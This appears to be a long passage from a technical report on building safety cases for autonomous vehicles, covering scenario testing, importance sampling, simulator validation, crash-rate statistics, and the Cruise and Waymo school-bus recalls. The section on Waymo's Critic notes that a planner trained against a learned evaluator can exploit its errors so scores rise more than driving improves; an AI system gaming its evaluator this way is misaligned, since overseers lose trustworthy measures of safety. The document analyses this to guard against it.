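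The same idea can put an error margin around each predicted position, as Lars Lindemann and colleagues did in 2023 to plan a simulated car's path through a junction full of pedestrians. A guarantee for the whole path has to hold at every step at once. If a plan has 50 steps and the developers accept a 5% chance of any error, the simplest approach allows a 0.1% chance of error at each step, which again takes about 1,000 recorded examples. Zheng and colleagues describe more recent work in which the error margin varies with the car's situation.

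The guarantee also applies only to the average over all dangerous trajectories. Suppose 2% of them involve a hidden pedestrian, and the checker misses one in 20 of those but none of the others. The overall miss rate is one in 1,000, which meets the guarantee, but the checker still performs poorly in cases like the parked van. The developers can calibrate that group separately if they have 999 examples from it.

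Developers have to repeat the calibration each time they retrain the planner, because retraining changes the trajectories it proposes and the old examples no longer represent them. But if the 999 examples are real mistakes by the planner, recorded with the sensor data of the moment, the measured miss rate already includes the failures that blind both the planner and the checker. If the planner makes one mistake per 10,000 hours, collecting the examples would take about 10 million hours of driving. Most developers will have to use simulated mistakes, and the guarantee then covers only streets and sensor failures like those in the simulator.

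## Evidence from scenarios and simulation

The main evidence in the worked case for the parked van is 8,000 simulated passes. The safety case must also show which situations the simulations cover, how often each occurs on real roads, and how much simulated driving differs from real driving.

### From a sentence to a test run

Engineers usually describe a scenario at three levels of detail:

- A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a car in the next lane moves in just ahead of the tested car". Engineers call this a cut-in.
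- A logical scenario gives the parameters and their ranges, for instance a gap of 2 to 60 metres.
- A concrete scenario fixes every value, so that a simulator or test track can run it.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, go through these steps for cut-ins. Outside testers cannot set the automated car's speed, so the scenario has two parameters, the gap *d* and the closing speed *v* when the other car begins to move sideways. The other car then keeps its speed and does not react. If we ignore response time, the automated car has to brake at *v*²/(2*d*) to avoid a collision. That is a gentle 1.5 m/s² for a gap of 12 metres and a closing speed of 6 m/s, and 5.3 m/s² for 6 metres and 8 m/s.

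The ranges come from recorded traffic. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public data set. They call a cut-in high-risk if fewer than 1% of the human drivers braked as hard as it requires, and infeasible if none did. They dropped the infeasible and trivial cut-ins and generated 36 test cases from the rest, most densely at the high-risk end. Each case runs three times because the car's behavior varies between runs, and a single collision counts as a failure.

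The starting point of a scenario limits what it can test. A careful driver who sees a slow queue in the next lane may open a gap before anyone cuts in. A test that begins with the cut-in does not measure this anticipation.

### Where scenarios come from

Hazard analysis produces the scenarios that engineers can think of, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a van. Crash records add situations that have already hurt people, and *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) generates tests from them. But most crash records describe the failures of human drivers, such as those caused by fatigue or phone use, so they may miss situations where a learned planner fails and people rarely do.

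Logs of ordinary driving show how often each situation occurs, but they contain few crashes. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a large US study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. After filtering, the data contained 55,920 ordinary 15-second segments and 90 crashes.

Adversarial search looks for failures of a particular planner. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial truck planner in a simulated motorway cut-in, adding errors to the other vehicle's perceived position.

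| How they chose the errors | Runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2,000 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarded for collisions and for plausible errors | 300 | 95% |
| Diffusion model, retrained on the most dangerous errors so far | 300 | 3% |

The reinforcement-learning search tended to repeat one pattern of errors. The diffusion model's nine collisions were more varied and required more plausible errors. In four of them, the truck physically could not have braked hard enough, so the other five count as failures of the planner. None of these percentages shows how often the planner would fail on the road, because the search selects the errors, and Warner and colleagues based the size of those errors on an assumed upper limit instead of measuring a real sensor.

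Researchers have concentrated on unusual situations, or "corner cases". *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviews 110 studies, 87 of which identify or generate such cases. Yet Liu and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A test programme made up entirely of unusual scenarios would therefore miss the conditions in which most crashes happen.

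### The careful human driver as a yardstick

Some collisions are unavoidable, so a test needs a rule for which ones count as failures. Under ISO 34502, published in 2022, an ADS should avoid every collision that is reasonably foreseeable and that a competent, careful human driver could have prevented. Traffic data determine which parameter values are foreseeable, and a driver model determines which collisions are preventable. The standard groups the causes of danger by the driver's task: perceiving (glare hides a car), judging (someone cuts in) and controlling the vehicle (the road is slippery). It covers only motorways and similar roads, so the developers of a city robotaxi have to justify extending it to parked vans and pedestrians.

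UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, includes a driver model with specific numbers. For a cut-in, it works like this:

1. The model driver notices the other car once it is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking.
3. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s².

If the other car is 20 km/h slower, the gap shrinks by 6.4 metres before the model driver starts braking, by 2.9 metres while the braking builds up and by 0.7 metres until the speeds match. The model driver therefore avoids a collision if the gap is at least 10 metres, and the ADS has to do the same. An ADS that starts braking after half a second would need only 6.4 metres, so between 6.4 and 10 metres the standard permits collisions that such an ADS could have avoided. The model also doesn't include anticipation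 of cut-ins, although a later amendment added a second model that brakes gently before a conflict becomes urgent.

Waymo's reference driver is a model called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"). According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the model's response time is based on data from human drivers who were looking at the road, and it depends on how quickly the conflict develops. Waymo can make the model respond faster or slower, which is roughly like choosing a better or worse driver from the population. It compares its system with NIEON on collisions and on collisions that cause injury, within groups of similar scenarios.

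In 2022, John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, replacing the driver who had to respond with either Waymo's system or NIEON, a model of an unimpaired, always attentive human driver. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's system avoided 75%. The estimated risk of serious injury fell by 84% with NIEON and by 93% with Waymo's system. NIEON is a demanding benchmark because real drivers sometimes look away. But the set of crashes was small, Waymo ran the comparison, and the result doesn't cover conflicts that the automated car starts.

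### Adding up the scenarios

To get from test results to a collision rate for the whole car, developers weight each scenario by how often it occurs:

*R* = λ₁*p*₁ + λ₂*p*₂ + λ₃*p*₃ + …

λ is the number of times a scenario occurs per kilometre, and *p* is the probability that the car collides in that scenario. The numbers in this example are invented. The second row matches the planner's allowance in the worked case.

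| Scenario | Occurrences per million km | Collision probability | Collisions per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 20,000 | 0.00002 | 0.4 |
| Someone steps out from behind a parked vehicle at the critical moment | 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Another car runs a red light across the planned path | 10 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

The total is 0.7 collisions per million km. An error in λ matters as much as an error in *p*. If people step out ten times as often as the developers think, the second row contributes 1.0 and the total more than doubles. Omitting a scenario from the list has the same effect on the total as assuming it never leads to a collision.

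### Oversampling dangerous cut-ins

The first row requires the developers to measure a probability of 2 in 100,000. If they simulate cut-ins in their natural proportions, they need about 100 collisions for a standard error of 10%, which takes 5 million runs.

Importance sampling reduces this number. Let *x* be a concrete cut-in, *P*(*x*) its natural probability and *c*(*x*) the probability that the car crashes in it. The testers choose cut-ins with their own probabilities *q*(*x*). Then

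*p* = Σ *P*(*x*)·*c*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) · [*P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] · *c*(*x*)

The two sums are equal because *q* cancels out. The testers can therefore draw runs from *q*, count each collision with the weight *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) and take the average over all runs. On average, this gives the natural collision probability, as long as *q* is above zero wherever a collision is possible. For example:

1. In natural traffic, one cut-in in 1,000 is both close and fast. The planner crashes in 2% of these and in none of the others, so *p* = 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002.
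2. The testers make half of their runs close, fast cut-ins. Each collision in such a run has the weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002.
3. They simulate 10,000 cut-ins. About 5,000 are close and fast, and about 100 of those end in a collision.
4. The estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.00002, with a standard error of about 10%.

The testers need 500 times fewer runs. Without the weights, they would report a collision rate of 1%, which is 500 times too high.

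The method depends on the testers' idea of what is dangerous. Suppose the planner also crashes in one ordinary cut-in out of 100,000, for reasons nobody has guessed. The true probability is then about 0.00003. There is a 95% chance that 5,000 ordinary runs include no collision, in which case the estimate stays near 0.00002. In the other 5% of cases, a single ordinary collision with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 0.0002. The method is still right on average, but nearly every test campaign gives a figure that is a third too low. This is a particular problem for learned planners, because their mistakes may occur where people don't expect danger.

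The weights also vary more in longer scenarios. If the testers change the probability of every move by every car, the weight of a run is the product of the corrections for all those changes. Doubling the probability of ten moves gives a weight of 1/1,024, and a few runs with large weights can dominate the average. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* describes this variance as a severe inefficiency in complex traffic.

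An alternative is subset simulation, which splits a rare event into less rare steps. The testers might estimate the probability of coming within 5 metres of another car, then the probability of coming within 1 metre given that the cars are within 5, and then the probability of a collision given that they are within 1. If each probability is 1 in 50, the probability of a collision is 1 in 125,000, but no step needs more than a few thousand runs. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already use similar techniques but find them hard to apply to scenarios with many parameters.

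### Training the traffic to test the car

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) at the University of Michigan found a way to use importance sampling in longer drives. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, they let simulated traffic behave naturally nearly all the time and changed only a few moves, so most factors in the importance weight are exactly 1.

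In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose those moves (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*). They rewarded it for reducing the variance of the resulting crash rate estimate. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and teaches the network nothing about crashes. They therefore removed these moments from the training data and joined up the rest. In one experiment, this eliminated 99.3% of the time steps.

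They then counted how many test runs it took to estimate a crash rate to within about 30%.

| Test | Runs in natural traffic | Runs in trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
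| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the track, a real car running Autoware drove among virtual vehicles. In the first test, the trained traffic caused a crash in 0.3% of runs, about 20,000 times the natural rate, and the weighted results matched those from 234 million natural runs. This match is strong evidence that the statistics work, but weaker evidence about real roads, because the "natural traffic" came from a simulator built from recordings, with varying road layouts and vehicles but no bad weather.

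The same group has since built an open-source simulator, described in *TeraSim* (2025), to find failures specific to each tested system. In 2026, Liu and colleagues used it to test Autoware on about 3,500 simulated laps of an urban course. They estimated one crash every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. At Autoware's rate, 100 crashes would take only 33,000 simulated miles, so importance sampling is hardly needed. The researchers gave Autoware the exact positions of all road users, so these crashes did not come from missed objects. Several happened because Autoware did not yield when it had the right of way, even though another driver plainly was not going to stop.

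In the separate test of individual skills, Autoware passed 6 of 14. It had no collisions in 50 cases with a pedestrian on a crossing, but it hit the pedestrian in 79% of the 33 cases without a crossing.

The group also tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 on a track with a dummy car and a dummy child, and the Tesla passed all ten cases. This shows that outsiders can test a commercial end-to-end system without the maker's help. The result is weak evidence about the Tesla itself, because a car with a 25% chance of failing each case would still pass all ten about 6% of the time.

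### Why replaying recordings misleads

The simplest simulation replays a recorded drive with the new planner in place of the original driver. The other road users still do what they did in the recording, which Waymo compares to "stepping into a video replay".

If the recorded driver passed the van at 30 km/h with another car 10 metres behind, and the new planner passes at 20 km/h, the replayed car does not slow down and hits the back of the tested car after 3.6 seconds. The cautious planner gets a worse score for a collision that a real driver behind it would easily have avoided. Replay can also hide danger, because a pedestrian who waited at the kerb when the recorded car was going fast will also wait for a slow car, although a real pedestrian might well step out in front of it.

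These errors grow as the planner's driving departs from the recording. A planner trained to imitate the recorded drivers stays close to the original path and appears to drive well, while one trained by reinforcement learning may drive better but still have more false collisions. In the simplest replay test, the planner doesn't control the car, and its plan is only compared with the human's. The small imitation network of Dauner and colleagues had the best score on that kind of test but drove badly when its plans controlled the car.

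Closed-loop simulation lets other road users and the sensor data respond to the car, so developers need believable models of how people react. These models can affect how planners compare. When *nuPlan-R* gave the simulated traffic more realistic reactions, learned planners improved relative to the rule-based PDM-Closed.

### Checking the simulator

Developers have to check the simulated people and the simulated sensor data separately.

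Liu and colleagues check their simulated human drivers against traffic statistics. They report 2.93 crashes per million miles in simulation, against 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. Their method adjusts how often simulated drivers make each kind of error until the mix of crashes resembles the real one, so the agreement mostly confirms that the adjustment worked. Predicting another city's crash rate without further adjustment would be a harder test. The group had no real data to compare for traffic density, speed or waiting times at lights.

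Sensor simulation increasingly uses generative world models, which are neural networks that produce camera images or lidar data for scenes that never happened. Waymo generates both from a compact description of the scene and can set the weather and time of day with a text prompt. One way to test the generated data is to recreate a recorded drive, run the same software on the real and generated data, and compare the detected objects and chosen trajectories. This is a better test than whether the images look real to a person, since a network can react to details that people do not notice.

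Developers can run this check only for conditions that someone has recorded. If a developer simulates snow in a city where it never snows, there is no real drive to compare it with. A world model also learns how people behave from recordings, so it may have the same gaps as the planner. For example, it may generate too few children who step out between vans.

### How the simulation gap enters the estimate

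Developers can use a small number of real drives to correct a large number of simulated ones. Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, train a network to predict a real-world measurement, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle, from simulation and other cheap data. Their estimate is

average prediction over many scenes + average of (real − predicted) over the real drives

If the predictions are always half a metre too optimistic, the second term subtracts half a metre. The estimate is therefore right on average however poor the simulator is, provided that both sets of scenes represent the streets where the car will drive and that the predictor was not trained on the real drives in the second term. A good simulator makes the differences small and consistent, so fewer real drives are needed.

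The reduction in real drives needed varies by method. *Sim2Val* (2025) paired 138 real drives through intersections with simulated reconstructions and estimated the average distance to the nearest vehicle as precisely as 807 real drives alone would have. *X4Val* does not need such pairs and reduces the variance by up to 38.4%, as much as adding about 60% more real drives would.

Correcting a simulator's estimate of the distance to the nearest vehicle is easy because every real drive provides a value. Correcting its estimate of collisions is much harder. If 138 real drives contain no collision and the simulator predicted none, the correction is zero, even if the simulator is badly wrong about the one drive in 10,000 that ends in a crash.

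For the parked van, the developers can avoid this problem by checking approach speeds. The share of real passes that are too fast is at most

*f*(simulated) + δ

where δ is the share in which the real car is too fast but its simulated counterpart is not. If each term gets half of the 0.1% limit, the developers need about 6,000 simulated passes without a failure, plus 6,000 real passes that they have recreated in simulation without finding one such discrepancy. Together these give at least 90% confidence. At ten hidden spaces per kilometre, 600 km of driving would provide enough real passes, although in practice the developers should spread them over many more streets. To check collisions directly, at one per 10 million km, they would have to drive tens of millions of kilometres.

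### Between and beyond the test points

Testing five values for each of two parameters takes 25 concrete scenarios, but doing the same for ten parameters takes almost 10 million. Testers therefore have to infer how the car behaves between the values they test.

Liu and colleagues make this inference explicit. They assume that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, with a smaller zone of similarity around riskier cases. They generate cases until the zones cover the parameter range at 95% confidence. The confidence figure depends on this assumption, which nobody has proved for neural networks. A planner that picks the highest-scoring of 64 candidates can switch from a slow approach to a fast one when the gap changes by a few centimetres, if their scores are nearly equal. Hand-written software has similar problems. In one roundabout, Autoware got stuck only when another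 car entered at a very particular relative position. The testers found this through random variation over thousands of laps, and the developers fixed it.

The number of scenarios is a poor measure of coverage. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 scenarios in which only four were distinct, while the other 48 differed in objects that did not affect the car's driving. Zheng and colleagues regard the number of neurons that tests activate in a network as limited evidence about the safety of the whole system.

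A small test set is more informative when its cases are chosen carefully. Qian and colleagues chose 118 cases from their pool to include rare situations, and weighted each case so that the set still resembles everyday driving. But 118 cases are very few for a safety claim. If they were a random sample, passing all of them would rule out only failure rates above 2.5% per 15 seconds of driving. The 48 features used for selection describe only the car's own motion and the nearest vehicle, so a child behind a van does not affect which cases are selected.

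Developers can estimate how often new kinds of scenario still turn up, even though no method can list the hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If a fleet records 10,000 conflicts and 20 of them are the only one of their type, the next conflict has roughly a 0.2% chance of being a new type. This figure can help developers decide whether to keep testing, but it depends on how finely they divide conflicts into types and does not measure how dangerous the new types will be.

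Where the test evidence has gaps, developers can rely on proven bounds for a small safety network or on a runtime checker. They can also remove from the ODD any streets that the tests do not represent.

### When developers tune to the test

A test loses its value as evidence if developers use it to improve the planner. Suppose a version passes the test if it has no failures in 3,000 simulated runs. A planner that fails by driving too fast in 0.1% of runs has about a 5% chance of passing. If the developers test 20 such versions, each on new runs, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

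Reusing the same 3,000 passes is worse, because the developers look at each failure, add similar examples to the training data and test again. Eventually the planner handles all 3,000 passes, but its failure rate on other streets may have hardly changed. Adversarial search has the same weakness, because a planner retrained on the errors the search found may fail in a different way.

Developers can correct for repeated attempts with modest extra testing. With 20 attempts, they can require 6,000 fresh passes without a failure for each version instead of 3,000, which keeps the overall chance of wrongly approving such a planner at 5%. They have to record every attempt, including the abandoned ones. The remedy for reusing tests is to use streets and recordings that the developers never see, preferably held by someone outside the team, or to generate new random scenarios for each release. Liu and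 colleagues randomise the traffic on every lap partly so that nobody can tune a car to the test, but a developer who knows the course can still tune the car to its roundabouts.

### Waymo's Critic and other learned evaluators

Waymo uses a neural network, the Critic, to evaluate driving because people cannot watch billions of simulated miles. Waymo says the Critic checks millions of road miles a week and tens of billions in simulation for unsafe, illegal or uncomfortable behaviour. Engineers concentrate on the most complex cases. When the Critic flags a problem, Waymo generates better alternatives as training data, tests the retrained planner in simulation and uses the Critic to verify the fix.

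An evaluator's mistakes directly affect the measured failure rate. If it recognises only 80% of the passes that are too fast, a measured rate of 0.1% means a true rate of 0.125%, which is above the limit in the worked case. To find the missed failures, people have to review a random sample of the passes that the evaluator approved. Missed failures would make up 0.025% of passes, so a reviewer would see about one in every 4,000. Reviewing mostly difficult streets would find them sooner, but the developers would then have to reweight the results, as in importance sampling.

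According to Waymo, without a good Critic the planner risks "grading its own homework". The risk remains when the evaluator is a separate network, particularly if it shares a foundation model with the planner. The Critic also helps train the planner, and a planner trained against an evaluator can learn to exploit the evaluator's errors, so that its scores improve more than its driving. Developers can guard against this by using one evaluator for training and another, built from different data, for the safety case. Waymo has not published the Critic's miss rate or explained whether it uses separate evaluators for training and the safety case.

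## Evidence from road driving, and what a software update does to it

In road driving, the pedestrians and sensor data are real. But serious crashes are so rare that measuring their rate takes a great many miles, and developers usually change the software several times before the cars have driven that far.

### How many miles without a crash

Suppose a fleet has crashes of a given kind at a rate of λ per mile, each independent of the others. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−λ*n*). If λ were 3/*n*, that chance would be e^(−3), or about 5%. After *n* miles without such a crash, the developers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*.

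In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to road deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3/*n* equals that rate when *n* is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Meeting the requirement would show only that the cars are no worse than the average driver. To estimate their death rate to within 20%, the developers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles.

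Assessing more frequent outcomes takes far fewer miles. The first row below uses RAND's national figure, and the other rows use the human rates that Waymo calculates for the streets where it operates.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one that show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Crash in which any airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
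| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |

A large fleet will have some injury crashes, if only because other drivers run into it, but its injury crash rate can still be compared with that of human drivers. Human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes over 10 million miles, so a fleet with seven is clearly doing better. The expected number of deaths with human drivers over the same distance is only about 0.1, which is too low for a comparison based on deaths.

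The rate of injury crashes is a good substitute for the death rate only if the two fall together. A planner that avoided nearly every minor collision but very occasionally drove into a stationary lorry at full speed could have a very low injury rate and a high death rate.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The counts below are calculated from the differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals use a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, with the human rate taken as exact.

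| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Any airbag deployed | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance, so the comparison depends on whether the human figures are fair. Waymo takes them from police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the same counties, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. The human injury rate comes to 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

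Waymo also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police, and raises the human figure accordingly. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. The airbag figures are not corrected this way and still show an 82% reduction, which suggests that the result does not depend on the correction.

Crash rates also need to be compared in the same units. Per million miles, the United States has 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet's crash rate is based on its own crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the 1.9 figure makes human drivers look much safer than they are.

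Waymo does not adjust its comparison with human drivers for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. They are part of the traffic that robotaxis replace, but including them sets a low standard for a safety case. The inclusion of older cars seems to make little difference. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than recent models driven by humans.

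The improvement also varies by crash type. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%, and these make up 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes. The published totals do not separate cases where the Waymo car was hit from those where it hit another vehicle. Needless braking by a planner or a fallback would add to rear-end crashes, so a safety case should report them separately.

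Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has driven too few miles. At RAND's rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, with a 5% chance of having none, so even a record of no deaths would be borderline evidence. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and by that count its record includes at least one death. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and somebody in another car died.

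The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The researchers reviewed the crash reports and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own estimate, though both depend on the company's mileage data. The reduction in all police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but there was little data.

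Critics mostly question how widely the record applies. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The comparison also covers only surface streets, so it can't be used to assess the freeway problems of 2026. Crash rates don't measure disruption, either. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the city's mayor backed a bill in Congress on automated vehicles after robotaxis caused traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctioned during a power cut.

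### What other operators publish

American companies have to report crashes to the federal regulator but not the miles they drive. Waymo volunteers its mileage, but according to IIHS the others do not. The institute found ten police-reportable crashes for Zoox and 50 for Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company. Without their mileage, it could not calculate a crash rate for either, and a crash count alone doesn't show whether a company's record is good or bad.

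Tesla publishes a comparison for Full Self-Driving, its supervised driver-assistance system, which its executives have called up to ten times safer than human drivers. A Reuters investigation, summarised in Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data* (2026), found that Tesla compared its own airbag crashes with a national rate that includes much milder crashes. In Waymo's figures, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles but only 1.61 airbag crashes, so this mismatch alone would inflate Tesla's advantage by a factor of more than two. The cars in the national rate are also much older. A person supervises every Tesla in the comparison, so the result measures the person and the software together and is very weak evidence that the software is safe with nobody at the wheel.

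### Which evidence survives retraining

Waymo's 271 million miles were driven with many versions of its software. The company pools the miles because dividing them would leave too few per version, and recent versions account for most of the total. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the service's effect on road safety, but a safety case concerns the version that is about to drive.

It takes many miles of driving to tell from crash counts that a software update has made a vehicle less safe. If an update doubled Waymo's injury-crash rate from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles, the company would need about 15 million miles to have an 84% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

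An update affects some parts of the argument more than others. Suppose the developers of the car in the parked-van example retrain only its policy and value networks.

| Claim | After retraining |
|---|---|
| People step out at a critical moment once in 100,000 passes | Still holds, because it concerns pedestrians |
| The car can brake at 6 m/s² | Still holds |
| The fallback can always stop the car after any command the decision logic accepts | Still holds if the decision logic, fallback and vehicle model are the same |
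| The checker misses fewer than one dangerous trajectory in 1,000 | Needs calibrating again on the new planner's trajectories |
| The planner is too fast in at most 0.1% of passes | Needs a complete new test |
| The fleet has fewer injury crashes than human drivers | Becomes a reason to expect a good result, but no longer a measurement |

A developer who expects to retrain often therefore has good reason to base as much of the safety case as possible on the first three rows.

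### Releasing an update

Regression testing runs the new version on cases that earlier versions handled, including every past incident. It is most informative when the developers run both versions on the same cases and examine each case where the results differ. If the old planner fails 50 out of 10,000 simulated passes and the new one fails 40, the new planner may have fixed 25 failures and introduced 15. Those 15 may share a cause that matters a great deal on certain streets.

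In a staged release, a small part of the fleet gets the new version first. Suppose an update makes the car run a stop sign once every 100,000 miles on average. A hundred cars driving 150 miles a day cover 300,000 miles in 20 days. Over that distance the fault would occur three times on average, and by the rule of three there is a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With 4,000 cars, it would occur six times a day. Starting with the small fleet means the fault takes longer to find, but far fewer people are exposed to it.

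Developers can also combine old and new mileage with Bayesian statistics. If the old version had *k*₀ crashes in *n*₀ miles and the new one has had *k* in *n* miles, a simple estimate of the new rate is

(*w*·*k*₀ + *k*) / (*w*·*n*₀ + *n*)

The weight *w* is between 0 and 1 and represents how relevant the old miles are. For example, the old version might have had 100 injury crashes in 150 million miles, and the new one 10 in 10 million.

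| Weight on the old miles | Estimated crashes per million miles | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.57–0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.49–1.19 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.48–1.71 |

Giving full weight to miles driven on the old software produces a precise and reassuring estimate, because those miles outweigh any sign that the new version is worse. The data cannot determine the right weight until the new version has driven so far that the old miles hardly matter. It is better to set a separate weight for each safety claim and justify it by what changed. An update to route planning might leave the weight for emergency braking close to 1, while a new way of predicting other road users ought to lower the weight for almost everything the planner does around them.

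### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators, each of which needs a threshold and a link to a particular claim in the safety case. When the measurement crosses the threshold, the developers have to reopen that part of the argument. For example, the average number of harsh braking events per week is an indicator only if someone has written down which claim it would contradict, and at what level.

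The parked-van case could have these alarms for every 100,000 km of driving (about a million passes):

| Claim | Alarm |
|---|---|
| The car is too fast in at most 0.1% of passes | 1,053 or more passes that are too fast |
| One critical step-out per 100,000 passes | 16 or more critical step-outs |
| The car can brake at 6 m/s² | Any emergency stop that falls short of this |
| The checker does not fail together with the planner | Any dangerous trajectory that both accepted |

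The thresholds in the first two rows each give a false alarm about 5% of the time if the claim is only just true. If people step out twice as often as the developers assumed, the second alarm has an 84% chance of going off. At the planner's collision allowance, the expected number of collisions over the same distance is only 0.01, so indicators like these can expose a false assumption long before anyone is hurt.

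A company with 200 indicators, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, gets about ten false alarms in every period and may learn to dismiss alarms. It needs to make most of the indicators harder to trigger and decide in advance what each alarm leads to, such as a speed cap or a return to the previous version.

### Cruise, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise found that its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to clear the lane.

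The failed claim was that the fallback takes the car to a safer state after a collision. The planner's ordinary driving was not at fault. The car misidentified what it had hit and did not detect the person underneath, and the rule for pulling over did not require it to check. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would remain stopped after such a collision. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

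Cruise estimated that a similar collision could happen once every 10 to 100 million miles. Even at one every 10 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 30 million miles for a 95% chance of encountering one. Hazard analysis was a much better way to find this fault, because an engineer can ask where the pedestrian might be after any collision.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began to stop and then drive on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces this to a software release dated 20 August. Waymo's software already had a feature that kept its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes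 classified a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing it, and the car moved off.

The fault was in planning, although a change to prediction exposed it. The claim that the car remains stationary until the bus turns off its signals failed, though the old evidence for it may have been sound until 20 August. The case also shows the limits of a staged release. If the fleet drove two million miles a week, the 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November amount to one every 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a trial of 300,000 miles would have had a 78% chance of producing none. A regression test with a long wait beside a school bus could have caught the fault more easily.

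Monitoring worked reasonably well, and there were no collisions. The first known event was on 22 September, and in October engineers investigated an increased rate of cars passing school buses. Waymo installed a correction on all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November and decided on a formal recall in December.

The claim that the correction works now looks doubtful too. Waymo believed the correction made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, but the Austin school district reported five more incidents that November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 6 November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into the recall. It found that most of the known incidents happened after the correction was complete, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Being better than human drivers is also a weak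 defence, because the rule is absolute and the people at risk are children crossing the road.

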